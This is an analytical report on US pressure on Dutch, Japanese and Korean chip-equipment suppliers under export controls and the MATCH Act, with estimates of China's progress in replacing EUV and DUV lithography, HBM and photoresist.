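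Beijing accuses Washington of breaking it too. In August 2026 Beijing retaliated against American telecommunications and homeland-security measures with controls on drone parts and an investigation into imported office printers, among other steps. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) reports that MOFCOM called these steps "generally restrained". Beijing left the minerals suspension in place. In November, a week after threatening countermeasures over the new American chip rules, it extended the suspension, which suggests that it prefers to hold its strongest measures in reserve.

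The negotiators have little time. According to the Finance.ua report, Washington first considered extending the truce by three to six months and Beijing wanted longer, but they settled on two months. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that Washington announced plans on 25 November for a new 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods, and that Beijing again reserved the right to respond. Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than four weeks before the tariff relief and the suspension of the October rare-earth rules expire.

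## Whether Washington can compel a foreign supplier

Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, plans to see Trump at the Miami summit and wants to discuss the MATCH Act. American law gives Washington a strong claim over ASML's machines but much less power over the Dutch government, which licenses their export. So far Washington has got most of what it wanted by pressing that government.

### From a chip in the machine to a licence

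The Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) is a set of rules, each covering particular goods, destinations and buyers. They apply alongside an older test of how much American content a foreign product contains. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a product can be "subject to" the regulations without needing a licence, because a separate rule imposes the licence requirement.

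Take an ASML immersion machine on its way from Veldhoven to a fab in Shanghai, with a light source from San Diego inside it. The content test compares the value of its controlled American parts with the value of the whole machine. For most destinations, including China, the American rules apply only if those parts make up more than 25 percent. (The limit is 10 percent for a few heavily sanctioned countries.) The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) values the 90 or so immersion machines that Chinese companies bought in 2024 at $5 billion to $7 billion, or perhaps $65 million each. If the American parts in one of them were worth $10 million, a figure chosen for illustration, their share would be

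10 / 65 ≈ 15%

and the machine would escape.

Commerce has set the limit at zero for certain lithography machines used to make advanced logic chips, unless the exporting country controls the same machine itself. In December 2024, it added zero limits for chipmaking equipment that contains even one American chip of a listed type. For a wide range of tools, the December 2024 zero limit at first applied only to buyers Commerce had specially marked on the Entity List. By August 2026, it also applied to any Chinese plant that the exporter knows will use the tool to make advanced logic or DRAM.

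The FDPR ignores the value of the parts and looks at the technology behind the product. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote two versions for chipmaking equipment in December 2024. They can cover a foreign machine in any of these cases:

- it is the direct product of certain American technology or software;
- it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product;
- it contains a part from a plant of that kind.

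The last case brings the most equipment under the rule, because a scanner's electronics are full of chips and almost every chip factory in the world uses some American tools. Commerce therefore tells exporters to treat even a single chip inside a machine as a warning sign that the rule applies.

This makes the San Diego light source less important legally than it looks. A Japanese company, Gigaphoton, also makes light sources for immersion machines, so ASML could in principle do without the American one. But ASML's machines would still need chips, and a single chip worth a few dollars, made in Taiwan with Californian tools, could bring a whole machine under the rule.

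The exporter must also know, or have reason to know, where the machine is going. One version of the rule covers the most advanced equipment bound for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The other covers a wider range of equipment when the deal involves a specially marked company.

Even then, ASML doesn't need an American licence under these two rules to ship the machine from Veldhoven. Commerce exempts exporters in the 33 countries listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*, including the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. The exemption depends partly on where the exporter is, so an ASML subsidiary in Taiwan could need a licence to send an advanced machine to China. The MATCH Act would direct Commerce to impose American controls on an ally's machines if the ally didn't adopt matching controls.

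Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a company that ships without a required licence faces a civil fine that can reach twice the value of the sale, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to Huawei in breach of the foreign direct product rule (FDPR). Commerce can also issue a denial order, which cuts a company off from American goods. The Chinese telecoms company ZTE halted its main business within weeks of receiving one in 2018.

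Washington can restrict American citizens more directly than it can restrict foreign suppliers. Since October 2022 it has limited what they can do to support advanced chipmaking in China, whoever employs them. ASML responded by telling its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers.

### How Washington obtained the Dutch controls

Washington had no such rule for chipmaking equipment when it first tried to stop an ASML sale. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed the export of a $150 million EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, the Commerce Department audited the machine and found that its American content was below the 25 percent threshold, so the department couldn't block the sale.

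American officials turned to persuasion, holding at least four rounds of talks with the Dutch. In June 2019 Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, he received an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology. The Dutch licence database that Reuters consulted shows that the licence had already expired unused on 30 June, and that the government granted no new one in the eight weeks when it would normally have considered a renewal. Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, says instead that The Hague withdrew the licence after Rutte's visit.

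In January 2020 the American ambassador confirmed US pressure on the Dutch government to refuse ASML an export licence for China, according to DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020). The Commerce Department was considering a lower limit on US content in foreign-made goods, which was a mild implicit threat, but Washington made no known offer in return.

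The January 2023 understanding also seems to have come mainly from persuasion, though by then Washington had restricted its own toolmakers and could ask its allies to do the same. At a meeting in Washington, the Netherlands and Japan reportedly agreed to restrict lithography tools above certain performance thresholds. The three governments never published the terms, so outsiders can't tell what Washington offered or threatened. Dick Schoof, who became Dutch prime minister in 2024, later said the Biden administration had "pushed very hard", according to Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025). He also said Dutch and US policies on China were aligned.

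Persuasion was slow. The American Enterprise Institute complains that Chinese chipmakers had about two years to stockpile machines before the Dutch controls covered the older immersion models. According to amuse on X, the House committee on China found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers sold $26.2 billion of equipment to Chinese state-owned companies in 2024, up from $9.5 billion in 2022.

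In October 2023 Washington began on its own to restrict shipments of two older ASML immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, on the grounds that they contained American parts. ASML then struggled to get licences in both the US and the Netherlands, and members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for Dutch sovereignty, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Croatian outlet tportal in *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*.

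The Dutch government took over the licensing of both models in September 2024 and copied the relevant American wording into its own rules. The American requirement could then lapse, because the zero-content exception for these machines doesn't apply if the exporting country controls them itself. In effect, Washington returned the right to decide each case to the Dutch government in exchange for keeping the restriction it had imposed.

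Washington had less success restricting servicing, where it relied on persuasion alone. Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) reports that Washington asked the Dutch government in 2024 to stop companies from servicing equipment they had sold to China before Dutch controls took effect that January. ASML kept servicing its machines there.

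The American rules of December 2024 claimed authority over a great deal of foreign chipmaking equipment, but exempted a list of allies that already had the power to control it themselves. A country outside the list can avoid the licence requirement for the most advanced tools by adopting equivalent controls. The exemption rewards countries for cooperating, but it is also a standing threat, because Washington can withdraw it by changing its own regulations.

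No specific American threat or offer was publicly known when the Dutch added measuring and inspection tools to their export controls in April 2025. The exemption gave the Dutch government a reason to keep its list close to the American one, but its own security concerns may have been enough to prompt the change.

### Why the heaviest threat is hard to use

If The Hague refused to go further, the harshest American response would be to cut ASML off from all American parts. ASML makes its EUV light sources in San Diego, so it would soon be unable to finish new EUV machines. Its customers, including Intel and Micron, have no other supplier. Existing machines would keep running while spare parts lasted, but new fabs, including American ones, would stand empty. Tesla says it has placed most of the initial equipment orders for a research fab in Austin, and Intel designed its next process to accommodate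 ASML's most advanced machines.

A small example with invented, unitless numbers shows how this affects the bargaining. Zero is each side's position today, with ASML selling to China under Dutch licences.

| What happens | The Hague | Washington |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague refuses and Washington does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The Hague gives way | −5 | +6 |
| The Hague refuses and Washington cuts off all American parts | −40 | −30 |
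| The Hague refuses and Washington fines ASML until it stops selling | −8 | +4 |

Suppose first that a cut-off is Washington's only weapon. Once The Hague has refused, Washington would rather do nothing than lose 30, so a Dutch government that was sure of this would refuse. But it can't be sure. Giving way costs it 5 and a cut-off costs it 40, so it should give way if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is higher than

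5 / 40 = 12.5%

A threat that Washington would probably never carry out can still work, especially if the Dutch consider the president unpredictable. It is also dangerous, because a miscalculation would stop EUV machine production for everyone.

Fines are a more believable threat. Washington gains 4 by imposing them after a refusal, so The Hague should expect them and choose to lose 5 by complying rather than 8 by refusing. This only works if the fines stop the sales. If ASML paid them and kept selling, Washington would have quarreled with an ally without reducing China's supply of machines.

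### Fines and market access

ASML probably would stop. On a $65 million machine, the maximum civil fine is $130 million. At ASML's late-2025 gross margin of about 52 percent, the sale earns roughly $34 million before research and other overheads. An illegal sale stops being worthwhile once the chance of the full fine exceeds

34 / 130 ≈ 26%

The real chance of detection would be much higher, since ASML can't hide a machine that size. It has plants in California and Connecticut, so American authorities could collect a fine, and its managers would risk prison. ASML applied for licences when Washington began to require them for the 1970i and 1980i, which also suggests that it would comply.

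The Commerce Department would first have to change its rules, because it can fine a company only for a violation, and under the present exemption there often isn't one. It could then compel ASML without persuading the Dutch government. Washington could also withhold American parts only from machines bound for China, which would leave TSMC and Intel unharmed.

Restricting access to the US market is a weaker threat. The United States buys only a small share of ASML's machines, and American chipmakers need them. Shutting ASML out, or putting a high tariff on its scanners, would hurt Intel and Micron. Tariffs on other Dutch goods would do less harm to the United States, but the EU sets trade policy for all its members, so the dispute would spread to 26 other countries.

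Although the EU sets trade policy as a bloc, Casteels points out that its members license exports separately, which lets Washington deal with one capital at a time. He argues that the Netherlands has far fewer substitutes for American markets and components than the United States has for Dutch consent. This is true of immersion machines bound for China, where American law can take the place of Dutch consent, but not of EUV machines bound for Arizona or Taiwan, for which the United States has no substitute.

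Washington can also pressure ASML without imposing a formal penalty. In July 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told ASML's executives that an EUV machine might have reached China. The company denied this and said it could account for every installed machine through remote monitoring.

### What a deadline does to the bargaining

The MATCH Act's deadline would make American retaliation more automatic. amuse on X argues that a fixed deadline strengthens one threat but weakens every offer a president can make. In its example, Jetten would immediately end servicing at several advanced Chinese plants, share intelligence on customers and let Washington check compliance. In return, the Dutch would keep deciding case by case on a defined set of older factories.

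Suppose this deal would leave The Hague worse off by 2 units and Washington better off by 5. A president free to negotiate could accept it, but under the bill he could do so only if the deal had the same effect as the American controls. The Hague would therefore have to agree to restrictions with that full effect or refuse a deal.

If The Hague is certain that the president will enforce the law, it gives way, and Washington gets 6 instead of 5. But if it sees a good chance that he won't, refusing becomes attractive. With fines as the penalty, the break-even point is a 37.5 percent chance of no enforcement:

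0.625 × 8 = 5

If the chance is 40 percent, The Hague refuses and Washington's expected payoff is only 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, less than half what the deal offered. The sponsors' case for a deadline therefore depends on convincing allies that this administration will enforce it, but the administration has approved large chip exports to China.

The record partly supports both arguments. The 2024 exchange over the 1970i and 1980i happened because Washington could relax its demand once the Dutch acted. But US officials were just as free to bargain over servicing and won no concessions.

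### Tokyo and Seoul

Japan and South Korea depend on Washington in different ways.

| | Tokyo | Seoul |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What its companies supply | photoresist, coater-developers, some immersion machines | HBM and ordinary DRAM |
| American legal hold | weak over photoresist; equipment exempt since 2024 | HBM for China needs an American licence; equipment not exempt |
| What it wants from Washington | defence, tariff terms, support against Chinese pressure | defence, tariff terms, licences for Korean-owned plants in China |

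The equipment rules of December 2024 cover listed kinds of machines and their parts, whereas photoresist is a chemical and contains no chip. If Washington wanted Japan to stop selling photoresist to China, it would mostly have to ask. Coater-developers fit the rules much better, so Tokyo Electron is more exposed to a change in the exemption than JSR is.

South Korea is not on the list of exempt countries. Unless Seoul adopts equivalent controls, a Korean toolmaker may therefore need an American licence for a sale that a Japanese competitor can make under Japanese law alone. Commerce says the exempt governments belong to international export-control groups and have the power to control the equipment, but South Korea belongs to those groups too. It was probably left out because it hadn't introduced matching controls on equipment, though Commerce doesn't say so.

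The annual licences for Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants let Washington apply pressure in small steps, for example by delaying one shipment of tools. Washington has no comparable leverage over Japan's photoresist makers. South Korea's best protection is the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), since a penalty that disrupted production would soon hurt Nvidia.

Japan and South Korea rely on American troops and nuclear weapons for their defence. Washington isn't publicly known to have made that protection conditional on chip controls, and withdrawing it would hurt the United States too, as cutting off ASML's parts would. American bases in Japan serve American strategy, and a war in Korea could destroy the factories that supply most of the world's HBM.

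The alliances probably matter more because they shape what each government is willing to argue about. Japan sees China as its main military threat and has its own reasons to limit Chinese chipmaking. South Korea worries most about North Korea and has more to lose from a dispute with China. After South Korea agreed to host an American missile-defence system in 2016, China shut dozens of supermarkets owned by the Korean company Lotte and cut tourism to the country. Korean officials have good reason to doubt that Washington would cover their country's losses if it sided with the US on chips.

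### How allies can resist

The Dutch cabinet has focused on stopping the bill before it passes. Jetten calls it disproportionate, and his government wants to separate it from the American defence budget, which is almost certain to pass, according to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ASML bespreken met Trump op G20 in Miami*.

Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, has also said that if the bill becomes law, the Dutch government will ask the administration not to enforce it. The administration could agree without openly defying Congress, because under the negotiated text that Eastland describes, Commerce could freely grant toolmakers permission to service machines in China. But the Dutch would then depend on a favour that Washington could withdraw in any later dispute, and an American official would make a decision that the Dutch government says is its own.

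The best-known legal defence is the EU's Blocking Statute, adopted in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It forbids European companies to obey the foreign laws listed in its annex, bars European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue for their losses. The MATCH Act isn't on the list, but the European Commission could add it unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

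In 2018 the Commission added the American sanctions on Iran that Trump was restoring to the list of foreign laws that EU companies are banned from obeying. The French oil company Total and many others left Iran anyway, because they valued American banks and customers more than Iranian contracts. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that the ban applies even if the US has not directly ordered a company to comply. It also told national courts to consider whether the penalty for obeying the sanctions would be disproportionate.

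The statute would expose ASML to Dutch penalties for obeying an American law that carries much larger penalties for violations, and it wouldn't help the company get parts from San Diego. ASML could ask the Commission for permission to comply with the American law because refusing would seriously damage its business, and it would have a strong case. If the Commission agreed, the statute would have changed little. It would probably be most useful as a signal that Europe considers the American law illegitimate.

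Europe could also retaliate. Arab News' *Dutch PM to discuss MATCH Act chipmaking export controls with Trump* reports that Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament in November that countermeasures were under consideration. After EU trade ministers met on 30 November, he said his colleagues agreed on the importance of a joint response but saw no need to say what it would be, according to Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE*. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since late 2023, allows tariffs and limits on services or public contracts when another country uses trade pressure to force a policy change. Using it requires a weighted majority of member states and takes months, and governments that want American help against Russia may hesitate to support its use.

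The strongest European countermeasure would be to withhold ASML's machines from American chipmakers. It has the same weakness as the American threat to cut off parts. ASML would lose some of its best customers, and European companies would eventually lose the chips those machines would have made.

The Dutch could respond more quietly, as they did in 2024, by writing much of the American restriction into their own law, keeping the power to license exceptions, and telling parliament that the decision was theirs. The House version of the bill is meant to keep weaker rules from qualifying, but American officials would still have to judge whether the Dutch rules were equivalent, and they might judge generously to avoid a dispute with ASML's home government.

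## How far China has replaced foreign inputs

Pressure on The Hague, Tokyo or Seoul can restrain China only while Chinese companies need what Dutch, Japanese and Korean companies sell. Chinese companies are working on substitutes for all of these inputs, and their announcements can make a product sound closer to the factory than it is. This scale helps to sort them:

- **laboratory result:** the principle works in an experiment;
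- **prototype:** a complete machine or product runs outside a factory;
- **customer trial:** a chipmaker tests it on its own production line;
- **volume production:** chipmakers use it routinely for chips they sell;
- **competitive cost:** a chipmaker free to buy abroad would still choose it.

| Input | Stage in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| EUV machine | prototype |
| Immersion DUV machine | customer trial |
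| HBM3, the generation before HBM3E | between customer trial and volume production |
| Photoresist | from laboratory (EUV) to volume production (older types) |
| Etching and deposition tools | volume production |

### The Shenzhen prototype and a weak light source

China's most advanced known EUV machine is a prototype in a guarded research complex in Shenzhen. Reuters revealed it in December 2025, and Jacobs summarises the account in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. A team that included former ASML engineers completed the machine in early 2025. It nearly fills a factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip. The official target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

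The prototype also relies on foreign parts. Its builders took components from older, second-hand ASML machines and from used Nikon and Canon tools, some of them sold at online auctions. About 100 young engineers take such parts apart and try to reproduce them. China would have to make all of these parts itself before it could build EUV machines in quantity.

The mirrors may be the hardest part to copy. A Chinese institute in Changchun managed to feed EUV light into a working optical system in early 2025, but its mirrors are less accurate than Zeiss's. Small shortfalls matter because the light bounces so many times. If each of ten mirrors reflected 65 percent of the light instead of 70, the wafer would get less than half as much:

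0.65¹⁰ ≈ 0.013, against 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, exhibited an EUV light source that it said produced 15 watts and had 90 percent Chinese components. The source was switched off, so visitors couldn't check its output. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares the 15 watts with 250 watts for an ASML source, and ASML has since demonstrated 1,000 watts. At 15 watts, each exposure would take about 17 times as long as at 250. As an illustration, if the 250-watt source needed 12 seconds of light per wafer, the Chinese one would need 200 seconds, which would limit the machine to 18 wafers an hour. Li (2026), *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts the source three to five years from mass production and names power and long-term stability as the main difficulties.

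That would be 2029 to 2031 for one component. ASML took twelve years to get from experimental machines to a production system, and at that pace China would have one in 2037. Chinese engineers could be faster, since they are copying a working design that some of them helped develop. Outsiders have also underestimated China's progress before. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to reach the prototype stage, when its prototype was either finished or nearly so.

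Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China is developing its own EUV machines. *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that he gave no date. Reuters' sources say Huawei coordinates the Shenzhen project, so Yu is in a position to know, but he offered no evidence of progress. He also described ways to improve chips without EUV, including one Huawei calls Logic Folding, which shortens signal paths and packs transistors more densely. Huawei hopes such methods will give it the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. That density alone wouldn't give its chips the speed or power consumption of a true 1.4-nanometre generation.

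### The claim that China has an ASML machine

China would not need a prototype if it had obtained an advanced machine. Howard Lutnick suggested to ASML's executives in June 2026 that China had done so, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Bloomberg first reported the meetings.

ASML replied that it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any part specially designed for one. *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* (Shilov, 2026) describes an internal ASML presentation that lists 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 retired, none of them in China. The machines send data to ASML continuously, so the company would notice if one stopped transmitting. Each machine weighs 180 tonnes, takes several aircraft to move and needs ASML's help to be set up again.

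American officials told Bloomberg they had information that ASML had exported related equipment, including systems for transporting EUV machines. They declined to share the information, saying it was sensitive. The Commerce Department hasn't commented on whether it has evidence of a complete machine in China, according to Verdict's *ASML asserts compliance with China export controls on EUV machines*.

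ASML's account is much stronger on the public evidence. It is weakest on the 26 retired machines, which are switched off and send no data, so ASML has to rely on records. The Shenzhen prototype could explain part of the American suspicion, because it contains old ASML components that could have reached China without ASML shipping them there.

A single smuggled EUV machine would matter more for what engineers could learn from it than for the chips it could make. At half its rated speed, one machine can print the logic for hundreds of thousands of accelerators a year, but only with spare parts and maintenance that ASML wouldn't provide.

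### The first Chinese immersion machines

China is further along with immersion DUV. Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company founded in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan of registered capital, has begun building the machines. It took in teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's established lithography company, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with ties to Huawei that began testing a prototype in 2025.

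In July 2026, Reuters reported plans to build about five Chinese immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking machines that year and roughly 20 in 2027, for buyers including SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, The Straits Times). Its source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Days later, DIGITIMES reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five and that they were being tested for 28-nanometre chips (*China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation*, 2026). Five machines under test amount to a customer trial, not the mass production that several headlines reported.

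Passing the trial wouldn't prove that the machines can make AI chips. A 28-nanometre chip needs only one exposure per layer, while Huawei's processors need multiple patterning, where each exposure has to line up with the one before. A misalignment of 4 nanometres takes up 9 percent of a 45-nanometre gap in a 28-nanometre chip, but 20 percent of a 20-nanometre gap. A machine could therefore work well at 28 nanometres and still ruin most of the dies on a 7-nanometre wafer.

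Analysts cited in Indian Defense News' *China Begins Production of Indigenous Immersion DUV Chipmaking Tools* (2026) want data on yield, alignment, speed and reliability over thousands of wafer runs, but no such data are public. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) gives 2038 as the date for the first viable Chinese machine capable of making 7-nanometre chips. That date seems to conflict with Aishengna's schedule unless "viable" means close to ASML's standard.

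SMEE is still developing machines under its own name. In November it claimed that more than 90 percent of the key components in its latest chipmaking systems were Chinese and that the systems were moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). That percentage can mislead, because if the remaining components include the lens or the laser, SMEE depends on foreign suppliers as much as before.

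### Hundreds of foreign machines and a low yield

For now, Chinese fabs print advanced chips on machines bought abroad. Hindustan Times cites an estimate of at least 340 DUV machines in Chinese fabs, more than double the number at the end of 2023. That estimate probably covers only immersion machines, since Chinese companies bought about 90 of those in 2024 alone. The often-quoted figure of about 1,400 ASML systems in China includes every kind, even older dry machines that can't print the finest layers. The two figures are compatible if about a quarter of the 1,400 are immersion machines, but the larger figure comes without a breakdown.

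Stockpiling has so far done much more than domestic lithography to protect Chinese fabs from a cutoff. More than 170 of the 340 machines arrived after the end of 2023, while Washington was pressing The Hague to restrict them. Aishengna would need more than eight years to build that many at its planned 2027 rate.

The foreign machines have their own limits when fabs use them for AI chips. Industry insiders put the yield of the Chinese method at about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80. The cost of a working die is

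cost per good die = wafer cost / (dies per wafer × yield)

The table gives a rough comparison based on Epoch AI's figures for the B200, whose wafer costs $17,000 and has room for 64 dies. The last row assumes, for illustration, that the extra patterning steps raise the wafer's cost by 30 percent.

| Case | Wafer cost | Good dies | Cost per good die |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% yield | $17,000 | 51 | $332 |
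| 40% yield | $17,000 | 26 | $664 |
| 40% yield, dearer wafer | $22,100 | 26 | $863 |

Halving the yield doubles the cost of a die, and the extra steps take it to 2.6 times. For an accelerator with two logic dies, the difference between the first row and the last is about $1,060, a sixth of what a B200 costs to make. Huawei or the Chinese state could pay that. (The comparison assumes that both yields refer to dies of the same size, which the insiders don't specify. Large dies catch more defects, and Epoch's guess for the B200 was 60 percent.)

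The loss of output is more serious. If multiple patterning needs three exposures where EUV needs one, and yields half as many working dies, each working die takes six times as many exposures. The extra exposures tie up machines China can't easily replace. Multiple patterning may also be close to its physical limit. David Dai, a Bernstein analyst, says Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have.

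### CXMT's high-bandwidth memory

EUV matters less for memory. Micron made one recent generation of DRAM without it, and CXMT can in principle do the same. CXMT's main difficulties are making enough good dies and stacking them.

At the start of 2026 CXMT was making second-generation HBM, comparable to what Korean companies first produced in 2016, and was reportedly skipping a step to develop HBM3. By June it was still struggling to supply HBM3 stacks of eight dies reliably, according to Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, an analysis by SemiAnalysis. They estimate that 35 percent of the dies work and that 70 percent of the stacks survive assembly:

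0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 25%

CXMT also has a commercial reason to expand HBM production slowly, because a wafer of ordinary DRAM earns more than a wafer of HBM during the shortage. At the end of 2025, CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM, and it doesn't mention HBM in the prospectus for its share offering. But Wang and colleagues expect it to make about 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028, because they think the government will push CXMT to support Chinese AI chips.

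How many accelerators could this memory supply? AI Frontiers guessed in February that Chinese companies would make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for some 600,000 accelerators comparable to Nvidia's H100. It assumed eight stacks per accelerator and that 70 percent of the finished packages work. The sum comes out only if "dies" means finished stacks:

7 million / 8 × 0.7 ≈ 612,000

If they were single DRAM dies, eight would go into each stack, and the result would be about 77,000.

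Judging by CXMT's wafer numbers, AI Frontiers must have meant 7 million HBM stacks rather than 7 million dies. A wafer has room for roughly 520 dies of about 121 square millimetres, the area of an HBM3E stack. At a yield of 35 percent, CXMT could make 7 million good dies from some 38,000 wafers a year, or about 3,200 a month. It was already using more wafers than that for HBM at the end of 2025.

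Even so, 600,000 looks high. If CXMT's HBM production rises steadily from 5,000 to 30,000 wafers a month during 2026, it processes about 210,000 wafers over the year:

210,000 × 520 × 0.35 ≈ 38 million good dies

38 million / 8 × 0.7 ≈ 3.3 million stacks

3.3 million / 8 × 0.7 ≈ 290,000 accelerators

That is about half the AI Frontiers estimate, and the true number for 2026 is probably even lower, because wafers started late in the year won't become finished stacks until 2027. Other Chinese companies could add some output. AI Frontiers calls its figures highly uncertain, and they predate the June yield estimates.

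The foreign stockpile is still larger than a year of Chinese production. The estimate that 13 million Samsung stacks could supply 1.6 million Huawei accelerators assumes no packaging losses. At the same 70 percent yield, they would supply about 1.1 million. Wang and colleagues report that some companies also still get foreign HBM3 through third countries, and think Chinese chip designers would prefer it to CXMT's if they could get enough.

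CXMT isn't competitive on cost even in ordinary memory. Its cost per bit for DDR5, the current standard type, is more than 30 percent higher than the three leaders'. The memory shortage lets it earn large profits anyway. A fall in DRAM prices would show how much state support it still needs.

### Photoresists by type

Chinese resist makers meet the smallest share of domestic demand for the resists that China's advanced fabs need most, as the table shows. The first three rows use industry-association figures cited in *光刻材料全链条国产提速* (2026), a note from the Chinese brokerage Founder Securities. The last row is based on a TrendForce report that Chinese EUV resists are still in research and development.

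| Resist | Wavelength | Met by Chinese producers | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| g-line and i-line | 436 and 365 nm | 20–25% | volume production |
| KrF | 248 nm | about 3% | volume production, on a small scale |
| ArF | 193 nm | under 1% | customer trial, with a few early sales |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | practically none | laboratory |

Estimates of China's domestic share vary for the oldest types of photoresist, and 中财网's *光刻胶国产替代加速 ArF验证突破引爆供应链重构* (2026) puts it above 30 percent. But all of these sources agree on ArF, the type used in multiple patterning. Founder Securities says a 40-nanometre logic process uses ArF immersion on only a few layers, while a 7-nanometre one can use it on more than 35. A Chinese immersion machine would still need Japanese resist to print Huawei's processors.

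A lack of proven photoresist is a bigger problem for China than a lack of volume. Nata Opto-electronic Material, one of the first Chinese makers of ArF resist, can produce 50 tonnes a year, according to TrendForce (2026). At 2 millilitres a coat and 35 layers, a wafer takes 70 millilitres, so 50 tonnes (about 50 million millilitres) is enough for roughly 700,000 wafers. ECNS's *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency* (2026) reports that Nata's revenue from ArF resist was only a little over 10 million yuan ($1.44 million) in 2024. Customers evidently bought far less than the plant can make, probably because they hadn't yet qualified the resist for most of their layers.

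Red Avenue, another producer, reportedly has over 40 percent of the Chinese market for KrF resist. If all Chinese companies together meet 3 percent of demand, that figure must be its share of Chinese producers' sales, not of the whole market.

Raw materials are a separate weakness, since an embargo could still halt production of a Chinese resist made from imported resin. *Shanghai AI Lab, Partners Develop Key Chipmaking Material* (Dou, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners announced stable production of a KrF resin with the help of an AI-driven synthesis system. According to Founder Securities, chipmakers have also begun to adjust their processes to suit Chinese resists, whereas suppliers usually adjust the resist to suit the process.

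China aimed to make 40 percent of the photoresist it uses by 2026, according to a TrendForce report from the previous December. Domestic producers had no realistic chance of reaching that share in the advanced grades.

They may now have more urgent customers. Chinese analysts say Japan began licensing exports of ArF and EUV resists case by case in late 2025 and lengthened reviews from 30 to 90 days. An analyst quoted in Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc chỉ tự sản xuất được 3% vật liệu quang khắc* adds that about 110 Chinese chip companies face closer scrutiny. But the Japanese government said in December 2025 that it knew of no change in its controls. Imports from Japan stayed high through May 2026, so any new licensing rule has served as a delay or a warning but has not stopped the trade.

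### Whether controls caused the progress

ASML and other toolmakers warn that export controls push China to replace their tools sooner. If they are right, Chinese programmes should begin or speed up after controls are imposed. The evidence from the programmes' dates is mixed.

| When | Foreign control | Chinese programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | none on these inputs comparable to today's | CXMT founded; Shanghai Sinyang starts work on photoresist |
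| 2018–2019 | Washington presses the Dutch to block EUV | recruitment drive for foreign-trained chip engineers; EUV effort under way |
| October 2022 | broad US controls on chipmaking tools | purchases of Chinese tools rise in the following years |
| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands restrict more tools | Aishengna founded in August |
| December 2024 | US control on HBM | CXMT expands HBM production from a very small base |

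Export controls didn't start the memory or photoresist programmes. Hefei paid for about 80 percent of the first phase of CXMT's memory project in 2016 and stayed with the company through nearly a decade of losses. CXMT built its technology on patents and documents from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker. Shanghai Sinyang began developing resists at about the same time, according to Toyo Keizai's *フォトレジストに露光装置*, and has received government money for it. The EUV programme fits the toolmakers' account better, since China's recruitment drive began in 2019, a year after Washington started to press the Dutch. But Beijing had already made chip self-sufficiency a national goal.

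The market share of Chinese toolmakers is a better guide than starting dates to whether controls sped up existing programmes. Bernstein puts their share at over a quarter of sales in China in 2026, up from under a tenth in 2021. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, reports that they supplied about 35 percent of tools installed in 2025, up from 25 percent a year earlier.

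The gap between these estimates may come from counting machines in one case and money in the other. If 35 of every 100 tools are Chinese and cost a quarter less than foreign ones, their share of spending is

35 × 0.75 / (35 × 0.75 + 65) ≈ 29%

Chinese companies also tend to sell more of the simpler tools, which would lower their share of spending further.

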